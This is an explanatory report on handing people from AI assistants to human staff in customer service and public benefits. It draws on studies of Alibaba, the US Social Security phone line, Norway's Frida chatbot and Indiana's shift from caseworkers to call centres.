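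- **Emotional:** another algorithm detected that the customer was frustrated or doubted the service.
- **Started by the worker:** the worker took over without waiting for an alert.

The study measured how long each chat lasted, whether the customer came back about the same problem within seven days, and the customer's rating from 1 to 5. Overall, 43% of chats led to a repeat contact. About 17% of customers left a rating, and the average was 3.57.

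Eligible chats were about 15% shorter with the AI, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower, a large drop on a five-point scale. Repeat contact rose by 2.3 percentage points. This could easily be chance, though an alternative analysis by the hour instead of the day found a similar, statistically significant rise. The AI may therefore have resolved slightly fewer of the customers' problems.

### How the outcome varied with the trigger

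Workers took over from the AI in 65% of the AI-eligible chats that Wang and colleagues analysed in detail. To see how each kind of handoff turned out, the researchers paired each of 11,069 supervised chats with a similar one that a control worker had handled from start to finish. They matched the chats on the type of problem, the customer's history, the worker's record, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message. The table shows how the supervised chats differed from their matches.

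| How the chat left the AI | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alert | 4,879 | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional alert | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Started by the worker | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| It didn't | 3,874 | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

The durations differ from those in the paper because the paper reports coefficients on the logarithm of duration directly as percentages, which is approximately right only for small changes. It gives a 64.6% fall in duration for chats that stayed with the AI, but the correct conversion is 48%.

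Customers lost some time in technical handoffs but ended up about as satisfied as those who had talked to a person throughout. The paper reproduces one chat in which a customer had paid 653 for a product and got 598 back. The customer was asking why the refund was too small, but the AI only checked that it had gone through and replied that there was no issue. The worker who took over noticed that the customer had left a service fee out of the refund claim, and refunded the rest.

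Something similar could happen to Lorna if an assistant confirmed that her case was closed and treated that as an answer. But a benefits worker would find the mistake harder to fix, because Alibaba's workers could issue a refund within the chat, while the first clerk Lorna reached could not reopen her case.

### Why late handoffs of angry customers went badly

Chats that reached a worker because of an emotional alert had the worst results, and Wang and colleagues attribute this largely to timing. These alerts tended to come late, after several fruitless exchanges. Technical alerts and the workers' own interventions came much earlier, when customers were only moderately annoyed.

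The workers also seem to have tried less hard with angry customers. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 after a technical alert. Wang and colleagues had a language model score the workers' messages and checked a sample of its scores against human judgments. Workers were proactive in 44% of the emotional cases and 58% of the technical ones, and they also did less to seek information and offer solutions in the emotional cases. Their empathy scores were about the same in both.

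Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation is learned helplessness, which means giving up after concluding that effort makes no difference. In their account, the chat already looks beyond saving when the alert arrives, so the worker saves their effort for other chats. Pay could also have contributed. Workers earned a quality bonus on chats that the AI could not take, but the paper describes pay for AI-eligible chats as depending only on volume. That might explain some lack of effort on AI-eligible chats in general, but not why angry customers got less effort than customers with technical problems, because the pay was the same for both.

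The evidence on timing is weaker than the randomised design suggests, because Alibaba randomised the workers but not the timing or trigger of handoffs. Chats are in the emotional group because the customer became frustrated. Customers in the matched chats only began in a similar mood, and many of them presumably stayed calm. People who become angry leave worse ratings whoever serves them, so some of the gap in ratings and repeat contact would exist even if every handoff had been perfectly timed. Workers may also have chosen to take over chats that looked easy to rescue.

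A direct test would randomise the timing of the handoff. When the software first detects mild frustration, it could hand off half of the chats immediately and let the AI continue with the other half. A difference in repeat contact would show the effect of the delay. Until someone runs such a test, the Alibaba results are good evidence that late emotional handoffs turn out badly, but only suggestive evidence that earlier ones would turn out better.

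Acting on the suggestion would still be sensible in many cases, because an early handoff often has little downside. If an assistant has no access to case files, it is clear from the first message that it can't find a lost form. Offering three general answers first won't help, and the person may be angry by the end. The decision is harder when the assistant has a fair chance of succeeding on the next try. In those cases, the possible damage from another failure should be considered along with the minutes the attempt would take.

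Emotional handoffs also account for less than a fifth of the total fall in ratings when each rating change in the table is weighted by the number of chats. Chats that never left the AI account for about two-thirds. Customers who stayed with the AI were no more likely to come back with the same problem, so Wang and colleagues think customers disliked its manner. But some of them may have needed a person and never got one. Repeat contact can't rule this out, since a shopper who gives up on a small refund doesn't come back either.

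### How the other chats gained

The AI also improved the remaining 94% of chats, which the treated workers handled themselves. These chats became about 2% shorter and their ratings rose by 0.09 points, with no change in repeat contact. The workers still had about three chats open at once, but the AI was now handling some of them. The workers switched away from each of their own chats slightly less often and spent about 6 seconds less away from it, out of an average of about 213 seconds.

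These gains are small for each chat but apply to many chats, so they roughly offset the losses elsewhere. Across all chats, the average duration fell by 3%, and neither ratings nor repeat contact changed significantly. An agency looking only at the overall averages would conclude that the AI had saved time without making service worse, and would miss that the customers who dealt with it were much less satisfied.

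The benefit to other people also depends on what management does with the time saved. Alibaba kept the same workers on both kinds of chat during the experiment. Wang and colleagues consider using specialists who only supervise the AI. Specialists might notice a deteriorating chat sooner, but they would spend their days with frustrated people and could lose touch with ordinary cases, and the other chats might lose the extra attention. In a benefits office, the gain could also disappear if the agency used the saved time to cut staff.

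### Newer assistants

Alibaba's system dates from 2024, and models are now far more capable. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, tested a newer assistant that answered questions about bonuses for referring a friend at the company T-Tech. For eight days, the company randomly assigned customers to either this assistant or its existing scripted bot. Each handled about 17,500 conversations.

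A higher containment rate, the share of conversations closed without a human operator, can come with better service. The newer assistant raised this rate from 63.3% to 80.8%, while repeat contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9% and operators spent 30% less time per customer. Professional assessors found at least one error in 9.3% of the newer assistant's conversations that they reviewed, compared with 25.9% for the old bot.

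Stoianov and colleagues compared a new bot with an old one, so their study doesn't show whether customers would have done better with a person. The 48-hour window would also be much too short for benefits claims, because a claimant who gets bad advice about a form may find out only when the next month's payment doesn't arrive.

Another version, trained to answer more like the human operators, matched their answers better but closed fewer conversations without an operator than the final version did (78.6% against 84.4%). It also made more unsupported claims, so its style may not have caused the lower rate. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a more human manner alone would reduce the need for handoffs.

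At Airbnb, a newer assistant design reduced the number of *offers* of human help. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an older design in which one model decided what to do and wrote the reply in a single step, so the reply could include an unintended suggestion to contact a person. In the new design, one model decides whether to escalate, and a smaller model that can't start a handoff writes the reply.

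In a small randomised test, replies that escalated outright fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, and softer references to human help fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. The number of handoffs stayed roughly the same. Many of the old offers had apparently made no difference, either because customers ignored them or because those who wanted a person found one anyway. The share of customers who solved their problem without help rose by 5.1 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from a 2-point fall to a 12-point rise.

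An agency should be cautious about copying Airbnb's change. An offer that most people ignore gives them one more line to read, and it may be the only sign to a hesitant claimant that a person is available. Airbnb's steady handoff numbers are reassuring overall, but they don't show whether the same people got through before and after the change.

### What citizens want a human for

Customer service experiments are of little use for understanding official decisions, where a person may want a human to judge the case as well as answer questions. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, studied such decisions with 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary systems for processing permits, all of which used some AI, and chose the one they preferred. The systems varied at random in features such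 as accuracy, cost, the right to appeal, and how much of the decision an official made. This design, called a conjoint experiment, measures how much each feature changes the chance that people choose a system.

The study covered work visas and two kinds of parking permit. Officials had little discretion over one permit because the rules were based on location, but a lot over the other because they had to judge need and caring responsibilities. The table gives the percentage-point change in the chance of choosing a system.

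| Change to the system | Work visa | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials make 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| No appeal is possible | −9 | −11 | −12 |

People cared far more about accuracy and the ability to appeal than about the official's share of the decision. Human involvement had a clear effect for visas, a weak effect for the low-discretion parking permit, and almost none for the high-discretion parking permit. For the high-discretion permit, respondents slightly preferred officials to make only a quarter of the decision, perhaps because they distrusted officials' judgments of who was in need. A larger human role did little to make people accept systems that were inaccurate or offered no appeal.

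Respondents seem to have valued the chance of a review more than an official's part in the routine process. The experiment can't establish this for benefits, because few respondents were likely to be applying for a permit, and even fewer to depend on one for food. "75% of the decision" is also an abstract quantity that applicants don't encounter.

*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,249 people in the US and UK, including many who were receiving benefits. In two of the experiments, participants read about an AI system that would decide claims faster than public servants but wrongly reject more people. They then marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

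On average, people in the US study would accept about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. In the UK study, which concerned Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, the figure was 5 points. Claimants were less willing than others to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points on the scale in the US and 5.7 in the UK. The gaps were modest but appeared at every combination of speed and accuracy in the studies.

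A third experiment asked people to choose between two AI systems instead of between AI and a human. Claimants gave a faster decision about half as much weight as non-claimants did, even though claimants are the ones waiting for money. The two groups differed much less over accuracy. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may have other priorities that non-claimants fail to recognise, but the experiment did not identify those priorities.

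Some participants in the UK study were also told that claimants could appeal to a public servant if they thought the AI had wrongly rejected them. Participants believed this, yet it made no significant difference to their willingness to let the AI decide. Horvath and colleagues' respondents strongly preferred systems with an appeal, but they were choosing between systems that all used AI, while participants in the UK study compared AI with a public servant. People can want a right of appeal in any system and still prefer that a person make the initial decision, and even a successful appeal may leave a claimant without money for weeks.

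Participants in both studies judged written descriptions of decisions and did not go through a handoff. Their views might change after an hour on hold or a useful conversation with an assistant. The studies are better evidence about whose preferences an agency should consult. Dong and colleagues asked non-claimants to predict how claimants would answer. The non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI by 6.4 points in the US and by 4.2 in the UK, even though the UK study paid them for accurate predictions. Having claimed other benefits in the past, or knowing someone on benefits, did not noticeably improve their predictions. Officials and engineers who put a value on a claimant's losses when setting a handoff threshold may well make the same mistake, so they would do better to ask claimants than to imagine themselves in their place.

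## What audits and records of running public services show

The claimants in Dong and colleagues' experiments judged imaginary systems, but the US Social Security Administration has had a real software assistant answering its national phone line since April 2025. The agency pays pensions and disability benefits to about 75 million people. In July 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to examine the waiting times. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2025), the resulting audit, compares the figures the agency publishes with others it collects, which makes it useful well beyond Social Security.

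### The Social Security phone line

The assistant asks each caller how it can help. It has answers to 74 frequently asked questions, and the automated menu can also do simple tasks, such as ordering a replacement Medicare card or giving the status of a claim. Callers who want a person can say "agent". During office hours, they then join a queue, and the system offers to call them back if the expected wait is over five minutes.

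The line received about 93.5 million calls in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). Automation handled 35 million and staff handled 33 million. Automation handled an average of almost 2.9 million calls a month that year, up from about 300,000 in fiscal 2024.

The real growth was probably smaller. Until April 2025 the agency counted the automated system's responses instead of calls, so someone who asked about a replacement card and then about an office's address counted twice. In September 2025, after the agency had corrected this, automation handled 1.6 million calls, according to AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*. Fewer people were calling by then, which explains part of the difference, but 1.6 million is still more than five times the 2024 average.

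The agency's claim that it served 65% more callers than in 2024 has the same problem, because "served" includes automated calls. Without them, staff appear to have answered about 33 million calls in 2025, down from 37 million in 2024, so the whole increase came from automation. That drop is uncertain because the 2024 figures come from an older phone system and the auditors did not check them.

### Three measures of the same wait

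The Social Security Administration's (SSA) headline figure is the average speed of answer, which it defines as the average time callers actively wait on hold before they speak to an employee. The agency counts anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. The SSA Office of the Inspector General confirmed that the published figures were accurate by this definition, and reported two measures that the agency no longer publishes.

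| Measure | Whose wait it covers | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | Everyone, with most callbacks counted as zero | 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Average queue wait | People who stayed on hold | 100 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Average wait to callback | People who took a callback | 152 minutes | 62 minutes |

The measures differ because most people take the callback: 23.8 million of the 33.1 million callers whom staff served in fiscal 2025, or 72%. The other 28% waited on hold for an average of 59 minutes, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. If the callback group is counted as waiting zero minutes, the average for all callers is about 17 minutes, close to the 15 that the agency published. Using that group's actual average wait of 109 minutes raises the overall average to about 95.

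Waiting for a callback is easier than waiting on hold because people can do other things in the meantime, so there is a reasonable case for reporting the two waits separately. But the agency doesn't tell people when to expect the call, so someone who can't answer a phone at work may miss it. A person deciding whether to call before a deadline also needs to know how long it will take to get help, and the average speed of answer is a very poor guide to that.

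The agency has made the confusion worse. The Social Security Administration's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* describes the fall from 30 minutes to 7 as a fall in "average wait time". In July 2025 the agency also removed callback waits from its public performance page. Nextgov reports that its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told lawmakers the agency had changed the measures to avoid discouraging people from calling. Kagan and colleagues found that people became more willing to try a chatbot when they could see the average total time in each channel, so an agency that wants more people to use automation has a good reason to publish the full waits, even though long waits would probably discourage some people from calling.

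### Calls that ended without service

About 25 million calls in fiscal 2025 ended without any service, and none of the three measures includes them. Some callers hung up while on hold, some heard a message telling them to call later, and some missed all three of the system's attempts to call them back. Others never got a callback because the agency cancels any that staff haven't made by the end of the day.

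These are failed handoffs, and they made up about 43% of the calls heading for a person that year, when staff answered 33 million. By September 2025 the failure rate had fallen to about one in five, leaving out any busy messages. Callers abandoned 911,000 calls in the queue that month, and staff answered about 3.5 million. Like the 74% rate in Massachusetts, these rates are based on calls, so one person may account for several failures.

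AARP describes one such person, Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in a remote Alaskan town who needed to change her bank details. She repeatedly called her local office and the national line without reaching anyone, and says the callback she requested never came. The agency's website locked her out because it did not recognise her middle initial. Her old account had closed, her payments had stopped, and the nearest office that could help was a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away. She got the problem fixed only after a senator's office stepped in.

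Turning callers away can make the average speed of answer look better, because people who never join the queue can't lengthen its average wait. In March 2025, 29.4% of attempts to reach staff met a busy message, and people who gave up in the queue had waited an average of 38 minutes. Both figures were the worst of the year. Yet the average speed of answer improved from 26 minutes in February to 20 in March. Other things changed between those months, so the busy messages may not have caused the improvement.

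### What happened to people who spoke only to the assistant

Callers who spoke with an employee could take a survey, and 87% of those who answered the relevant question said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. Callers who dealt only with automation got no survey. They could leave feedback on the agency's website, but so could people who used other channels. The agency therefore has no comparable figure for these callers, who are the larger of the two groups it counts as served.

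The Social Security Administration counts callers as having abandoned its automated phone system if they hang up without giving a response or completing a task, as 3.8 million did between May and September 2025. A caller who explains her problem, hears an irrelevant answer and hangs up would apparently count as served. The agency's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* lists serving more phone customers through self-service as a formal goal, so managers have a reason to want the number of callers counted as served to rise.

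AARP tested the assistant by calling the line about 25 times. On some calls it could not answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. On others it confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, a separate benefit for people with little money. When a tester asked how to estimate her benefit, it recommended the agency's website in general terms and invited her to hang up if she was finished. When she repeated the question, the answer mentioned online estimates but was mostly about applying. AARP acknowledges that the tests were informal, and they don't show how often the assistant fails.

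Kristen Dama, a lawyer at Community Legal Services of Philadelphia, told AARP about a client who wanted to know whether the agency had processed her request to reconsider an overpayment. The assistant gave her information about railroad pensions and domestic partnerships. Better general answers could not have told her what had happened to her request, so the assistant should have passed her to a person at once. Dama said it had cut off other clients after classing their questions as answered. Many of her clients have mental health or cognitive problems and need a trained person to help them work out what to ask. She also said the assistant had improved dramatically since its launch.

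Legal aid lawyers' reports show which failures the agency's records would miss, but not how common those failures are, because the lawyers mostly hear from people whose calls went badly. A cheap way to find out more would be to survey a random sample of people who used the automated line, asking briefly whether they got what they called for.

### Why the waits fell

The SSA Office of the Inspector General concluded that phone service had improved in fiscal 2025, and all three measures support this. It credited a new phone system and changes in staffing. The assistant was part of the new system, but several other things changed around the same time:

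- **Demand:** the agency attributed a surge in calls from January to March to a new law affecting more than 3.2 million beneficiaries. The surge then passed.
- **Capacity:** the old phone system could hold about 12,000 calls before people got busy messages. Some queues in the new one can hold 40,000.
- **Staff:** the number of employees available for the line fell from about 4,700 in October to just over 4,000 in June. In July the agency began assigning about 1,000 field office workers to it each day.

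The average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July, when the extra staff arrived. The added staff seems to have caused this drop, since the assistant had already been running for three months. Between April and May, the average had fallen by five minutes while staff numbers were shrinking. The assistant may have helped then, but the line also served about 1.5 million fewer callers in May, so falling demand could also explain the improvement. These records can't show how much the assistant contributed. To find out, the agency could send a random sample of callers straight to the staff queue and compare their waits, repeat calls and outcomes with everyone else's.

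The audit did not measure how the extra staffing affected field offices, whose employees don't serve visitors on the days they answer the national line. Management told the auditors that it had seen no major problems so far, but critics quoted in ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026) say that such temporary shifts move the bottleneck instead of removing it. Bisignano dismissed the criticism.

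The Social Security Administration's average speed of answer was 5.6 minutes for fiscal 2026, down from 28 in 2024, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). The agency also reported that it had no busy messages in the last six months of the year, that its answer rate was the highest in more than a decade, and that automation handled 40% of calls. For July alone, the Social Security Administration (2026) reported an average speed of answer of 0.6 minutes.

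An average wait of 0.6 minutes could describe two different phone lines. On one, an employee picks up almost every call within a minute. On the other, 95% of callers accept a callback, which counts as zero, and the rest hold for 12 minutes. The lack of busy messages doesn't show which is closer to the truth, because an agency can eliminate them by letting the queue grow. The record answer rate is stronger evidence of a real improvement, and fewer people would be offered a callback if most expected waits were under five minutes. The agency could clear this up by publishing how many people took callbacks and how long they waited.

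The size of the improvement also depends on the starting point. A May statement from the Social Security Administration (2026) measures progress from "42 minutes in fiscal year (FY) 2024", but the August statement uses 34 minutes for that year and the October figures use 28. The audit shows that 42 minutes was a one-month peak, in November 2023. Measured from the yearly average of about 28 minutes, the fall to the 6.6 minutes reported in May is 76%, which is still large but less than the 84% the agency claimed.

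The figures for local offices are harder to interpret. Newsroom America's *Social Security Expands Phone, Online and Mobile Services for Alaska* (2026) reports the agency's statement that the answer rate in Alaska's field offices nearly doubled in fiscal 2026. It doesn't give the rate, so a caller like Taylor can't tell how likely she is to get through. The agency has also sent mobile teams to remote parts of the state, which may do more for people who live a ferry trip from an office.

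### How staff and a chatbot shared the work in Norway

The Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration (NAV) runs the country's benefits and pensions. Its chatbot, Frida, started in 2018 and passes people to staff within the same chat. For *Developing human/AI interactions for chat-based customer services* (2022), Vassilakopoulou, Haug and colleagues worked with NAV staff in a series of workshops to learn how they used Frida. The chatbot handled most inquiries alone and transferred about one in five.

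The staff described Frida as a filter that handled routine questions, such as where to find a form or how long a case would take, and left them the complicated ones. Its main weakness was a lack of context. The answer to a question about sickness benefit can depend on whether an employee or an employer is asking, and Frida did not necessarily have that information, while a human agent could ask.

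While chatting with citizens, staff also asked Frida to look up or confirm rules, since its answers reflected the latest regulations. Its designers had not planned this use. Staff treated a sudden rush of questions to Frida on one topic as a sign that something had broken, and they could then write a new answer, update the website and record a message for callers. Parmiggiani, Vassilakopoulou and Pappas (2024) found a similar change at another public-sector chatbot, Selma, where training the software became part of the caseworkers' job.

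Frida's handoffs were warm, because the employee received the transcript. One employee said that the citizen first got an automatic message with the employee's name, a notice that a person had taken over and a request for a minute to read the earlier conversation. The employee then looked for the misunderstanding that had caused the transfer and continued from there. Citizens often explained their case more fully once they reached a person, but the employee still had to ask the right questions. Reading the transcript took time, especially for staff with up to three chats open, and staff wanted Frida to write a short summary.

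According to the staff, a good handoff needed a record of what had already happened, time to read it, and someone who could work out what had gone wrong. The employee's access to the case also matters. McVey (2025), a NAV employee, explains in *Chatboten Frida og utvikling i kanalbruk hos Nav*, an analysis of how people use NAV's channels, that chat staff can discuss a person's own case if the person has logged in. The live chat agents in New York's WIC pilot could not discuss people's own cases, which is largely why that pilot added so little.

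Vassilakopoulou and colleagues drew their evidence from the people doing the work, and two of the four researchers were NAV employees. The researchers did not ask citizens how their handoffs went or measure whether their problems were solved, so the study is a better source on how to run a handoff than on how well Frida's handoffs worked.

### What happened when NAV hid its chatbot

At peak times, Frida handled as many inquiries as 220 employees could have. This saved staff work only if the people using Frida would otherwise have contacted staff. A change to NAV's website partly tested whether they would have. From September 2020, an icon for Frida appeared on every page. In June 2022, NAV hid the icon because demand had eased and the chatbot had accessibility faults. People could still reach Frida from the front page, the contact page and a few others.

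McVey compared monthly contacts with staff before and after the change, using a statistical model to test for a sudden jump away from the existing trend. If Frida had been keeping many people away from staff, contacts should have risen when Frida became harder to find, but they did not appear to. Contacts fell from 4.6 million in 2021 to 4.4 million in 2022, and continued falling to 4 million in 2024.

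According to McVey, the likely explanation is that many people contact NAV about their own case, which Frida can't discuss. Frida's users were also less likely to say they got an answer than people who used phone, staffed chat or written messages. Use of Frida was related to use of the website's search engine, which suggests that people treat the two as alternatives. Many of the inquiries Frida handled may therefore have replaced searches rather than phone calls.

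The test has weaknesses. It had no comparison group, Norway had lifted its pandemic restrictions a few months earlier, and Frida never disappeared completely. People also enter the staffed chat through Frida, so hiding the icon made one route to a person less visible too. The test could have missed a small effect on phone calls. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt any savings estimate that counts each automated answer as a call avoided, including the estimate that GOV.UK Chat could handle up to half of the calls to government call centres.

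NAV's remaining contacts have also become longer, probably because people now solve more of the simple problems themselves. An agency that cut staff in proportion to the fall in calls would therefore be understaffed.

### Where people on benefits get stuck

Some people don't realise that they need a handoff. Code for America studied Wanda, New York's WIC assistant, and found that nearly half of its users believed they were starting an application, though Wanda could only give them information. A mother who answers its questions and closes the window may think she has applied and wait for a decision. She wouldn't ask for a person, show frustration or get a wrong answer, so most of the signals that trigger a handoff would be missing, and her conversation would count as a success in the containment rate.

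The best remedy in her case may be a statement at the start that the assistant can't take applications, with a link to the place that can. Code for America recommends telling people what an assistant can and can't do, and connecting both the assistant and staff to the case systems. It also found that people get frustrated when an assistant can't deal with their circumstances, such as a change in household income or a complicated eligibility question. Many of them are on a bus, at a playground or between jobs at the time, so if they're told to call an office later, they may lose the only free minutes they have that day.

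Software can handle some of these tasks without a person if it is connected to the right systems. A chatbot that Code for America helped design for Maryland's summer food benefit could tell families whether they needed to apply and let them update their address. Letting an assistant complete a task can prevent more handoffs than improving its explanations.

### America.gov and GOV.UK Chat

America.gov could easily repeat Wanda's problem on a national scale. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the service draws on more than 29,000 official sources and can guide people through an application, but can't yet file one. It takes questions by voice in English, Spanish and French, and people can upload a PDF from an agency and ask about it, which could help them understand a confusing notice. But the service requires no account or proof of identity, so it can't check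 whether an agency received a form like Wanda's.

Using official sources doesn't guarantee correct answers either. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) asked the chatbot 37 questions and got both right and wrong answers. The site advises people to double-check important information, but Oberoi's description of the launch mentions no way to reach a person for that. A link to USAGov's live agents would be a sensible first step, though only for general questions. According to USAGov's *gXCC Contact Center*, these agents take calls and chats in English and Spanish.

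The need for a proper handoff will grow as the site takes on more tasks. The president has signed an order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with it, according to *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door* (Robles, 2026). Once people can submit applications there, they will also come back to ask why one has stalled, and the answer will often be in an agency's files.

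GOV.UK Chat is in a similar position, since it can ask a clarifying question but can't look into anyone's case. The Government Digital Service's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025) calls it an experimental tool and offers a contact form for feedback on the app. Feedback may eventually improve the software, but it won't restore anyone's benefit. The planned transfer to departments' own support staff would be a real handoff if those staff can open the person's case.

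| Service | What it can do about a person's own case | Route to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security phone line | Some simple tasks, such as giving a claim's status | Say "agent", then hold or take a callback |
| Frida, Norway | Nothing | Staffed chat in office hours, with the transcript |
| GOV.UK Chat | Nothing | Transfer within the chat is a longer-term aim |
| America.gov | Explain a document the person uploads | None mentioned at launch |

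Singapore began testing a similar government chatbot in August 2026. Officials said it does not replace helplines or the officers who speak with the public, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). Keeping helplines open is valuable because people can call them directly. But someone who starts with the chatbot still has to find out which helpline she needs and call it herself. If she then has to explain everything again, this amounts to a cold transfer.

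## What happened when benefits agencies took caseworkers away

Social Security's callers could at least say "agent" and join a queue. Other agencies have removed caseworkers from most of the process and relied on call centres, online forms and automatic calculations. Economists and public inquiries have since studied what happened to the people these agencies served. The systems ran on fixed rules and form letters and could not hold a conversation, so the findings show what people lose when the human channel is missing, but not how often a modern assistant would fail to notice that someone needs it.

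### Indiana's move from caseworkers to call centres

Until 2007, a family on benefits in Indiana had a local caseworker who met them in person and guided them through the whole application. The governor, Mitch Daniels, thought the system was wasteful and full of fraud. In December 2006 the state awarded IBM a ten-year contract worth $1.3 billion to help run a new system where people applied online or by phone. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. Each task in a case went into a computerised queue, so people spoke to a different operator every time they called.

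In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Wu and Meyer (2023) measured the effect on SNAP, Medicaid (the public health insurance for people on low incomes) and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF, which pays cash to poor families with children). They could do this because the state introduced the system in stages, starting with 12 counties in October 2007 and adding 27 in March 2008 and 20 in May 2008. The system then performed so badly that the state stopped the expansion, which left 33 counties with their caseworkers.

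Wu and Meyer compared the change in enrolment in the automated counties with the change in the others over the same months, a method called difference-in-differences. They needed this comparison because a recession was pushing enrolment up across the state. In the counties that automated in 2008, the share of people on SNAP fell by 3% or less in the first six months, but it was rising steadily elsewhere, so the drop relative to other counties was larger.

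The automated counties were poorer and more rural than the others. The method allows for such differences as long as enrolment in both groups would have followed the same trend without the new system. That assumption is believable because SNAP enrolment in the two groups had moved almost in parallel for 18 years, through several recessions. Wu and Meyer also checked Social Security and Medicare, which IBM's system did not handle, and found no significant effect on either.

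The table shows the estimated effects. The last column covers the first three years, and the six-year figures date from about four years after Indiana ended IBM's contract.

| Programme | Enrolment after one year | Enrolment after six years | Monthly chance of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANF | −24% | No difference | +1.05 points (weak evidence) |
| SNAP | −15% | −3% (could be chance) | +0.74 points |
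| Medicaid | −4% | −2% | No clear change |

The programmes differ most in how often people have to prove that they still qualify. TANF families renewed every six months and had to report every change in income, while most people on Medicaid renewed once a year. But TANF families also tend to be worse off, so they might have coped less well with the new system anyway.

To separate these explanations, Wu and Meyer looked at people who had been on all three programmes before the change. Their TANF enrolment fell by 11.5% over three years, their SNAP enrolment by 4.2% and their Medicaid enrolment hardly at all. Since the same people kept one benefit and lost another, differences in what the programmes demanded seem to explain most of the gap. Medicaid patients may also have had more help, since hospitals and clinics have a financial reason to get uninsured patients enrolled.

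For an agency with an AI assistant, this suggests that lacking a human channel does more damage the more often people have to deal with the agency. A programme that requires a form every six months gives a claimant like Lorna twice as many chances to get stuck as one that requires it once a year.

### Who lost benefits in Indiana

In Indiana, the hassle seems to have filtered out some new applicants with weaker claims. After automation, people joining SNAP in the affected counties had past incomes 8.9% lower and a disability rate 6.7% higher than expected from the comparison, apparently because better-off applicants had dropped out. Indiana's overpayment rate also fell sharply after 2008, so some of those who dropped out probably did not qualify.

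At renewal, the burden fell on needier people. Those who left SNAP in the automated counties had past incomes 7.9% lower than the comparison predicted, a disability rate 5.1% higher, and benefits 3.6% larger. Wu and Meyer argue that a difficult process removes people at both extremes of need. It removes those who don't need the benefit enough to persist, who are common among first-time applicants, and those who need it badly but can't manage the paperwork, who are common among people who have been on benefits for a while.

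Officials could easily miss this, because the people remaining on SNAP were slightly needier on average than before, which made the screening appear to have worked. To notice it, they would have to look separately at who was joining and who was leaving.

An AI service should therefore hand people off more readily during a renewal than during a general enquiry. The person already depends on the money, and the people most likely to fail to renew are those who would be harmed most by losing it. SNAP enrolment also fell by about 8 points more in counties with above-average poverty.

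### What happened when people in Indiana called

Callers overwhelmed the new call centres soon after they opened, and tens of thousands of calls went unanswered. IBM also required people to resend documents that the local office already held on paper, and many of them then sat unprocessed. The backlog was about 11,000 documents in December 2007, and by early 2009 the number of lost documents had reached nearly 283,000.

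The agency often treated a missing document as a refusal to cooperate, which was grounds for denial. According to the ACLU, which supported the claimants in a lawsuit over the system, people had to send as many as 20 to 30 documents, and one missing item was enough for a denial. The denial letters didn't identify the item. Someone who had sent everything could learn only that she had "failed to cooperate", not what she needed to correct.

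One woman missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She called IBM's centre to explain, but lost her benefits anyway. A caseworker with the authority to excuse the interview could have stopped this during the call, because she had already given all the information needed. She did reach a person, but the state had kept the final decision on eligibility for itself and many operators had little training, so nobody on the call fixed the problem. A caseworker who already knew her might have rearranged the interview while she was in hospital.

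Some call-centre staff fell so far behind that they sometimes recommended denying a case early, because a denied case no longer counted as late. Wu and Meyer say the applicant was then told to reapply or appeal, either of which could take months.

The lawsuit reached the Indiana Supreme Court, which held in *Perdue v. Gargano* (Justia, 2012) that the denial notices explained too little to satisfy constitutional due process. The court also held that Sheila Perdue, a disabled claimant, had a right to reasonable help in applying, but that this did not necessarily mean a caseworker. A clearer notice would have helped people who could fix the problem alone, but not the woman in hospital, who already knew what had gone wrong.

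The Indiana study can't isolate the effect of losing a caseworker, because IBM changed several other things at once. Fewer people would presumably have dropped out of the programmes if the call centre had answered its phones and kept track of its post. The estimates are also less certain because counties joined in groups, so a local shock could have affected a whole group together. When Wu and Meyer allowed for this, the evidence for the falls in SNAP and TANF weakened, and the fall in Medicaid could have been chance. However, comparisons with counties just across the state border gave very similar results for SNAP.

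Indiana ended IBM's contract in December 2009 and moved eligibility decisions back to local offices. Not everyone who had dropped out came back, which is a reason to be cautious about quick trials. An agency can switch off a bad system in a day, but people who lost Medicaid because of it may not learn that applying has become easier.

### When Social Security offices closed

Local offices can also close without any new technology. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied disability claims around closed Social Security field offices. Applications fell by 10%, and the number of disability recipients fell by 16%. The decline persisted and was largest among people with moderately severe conditions and those with little education.

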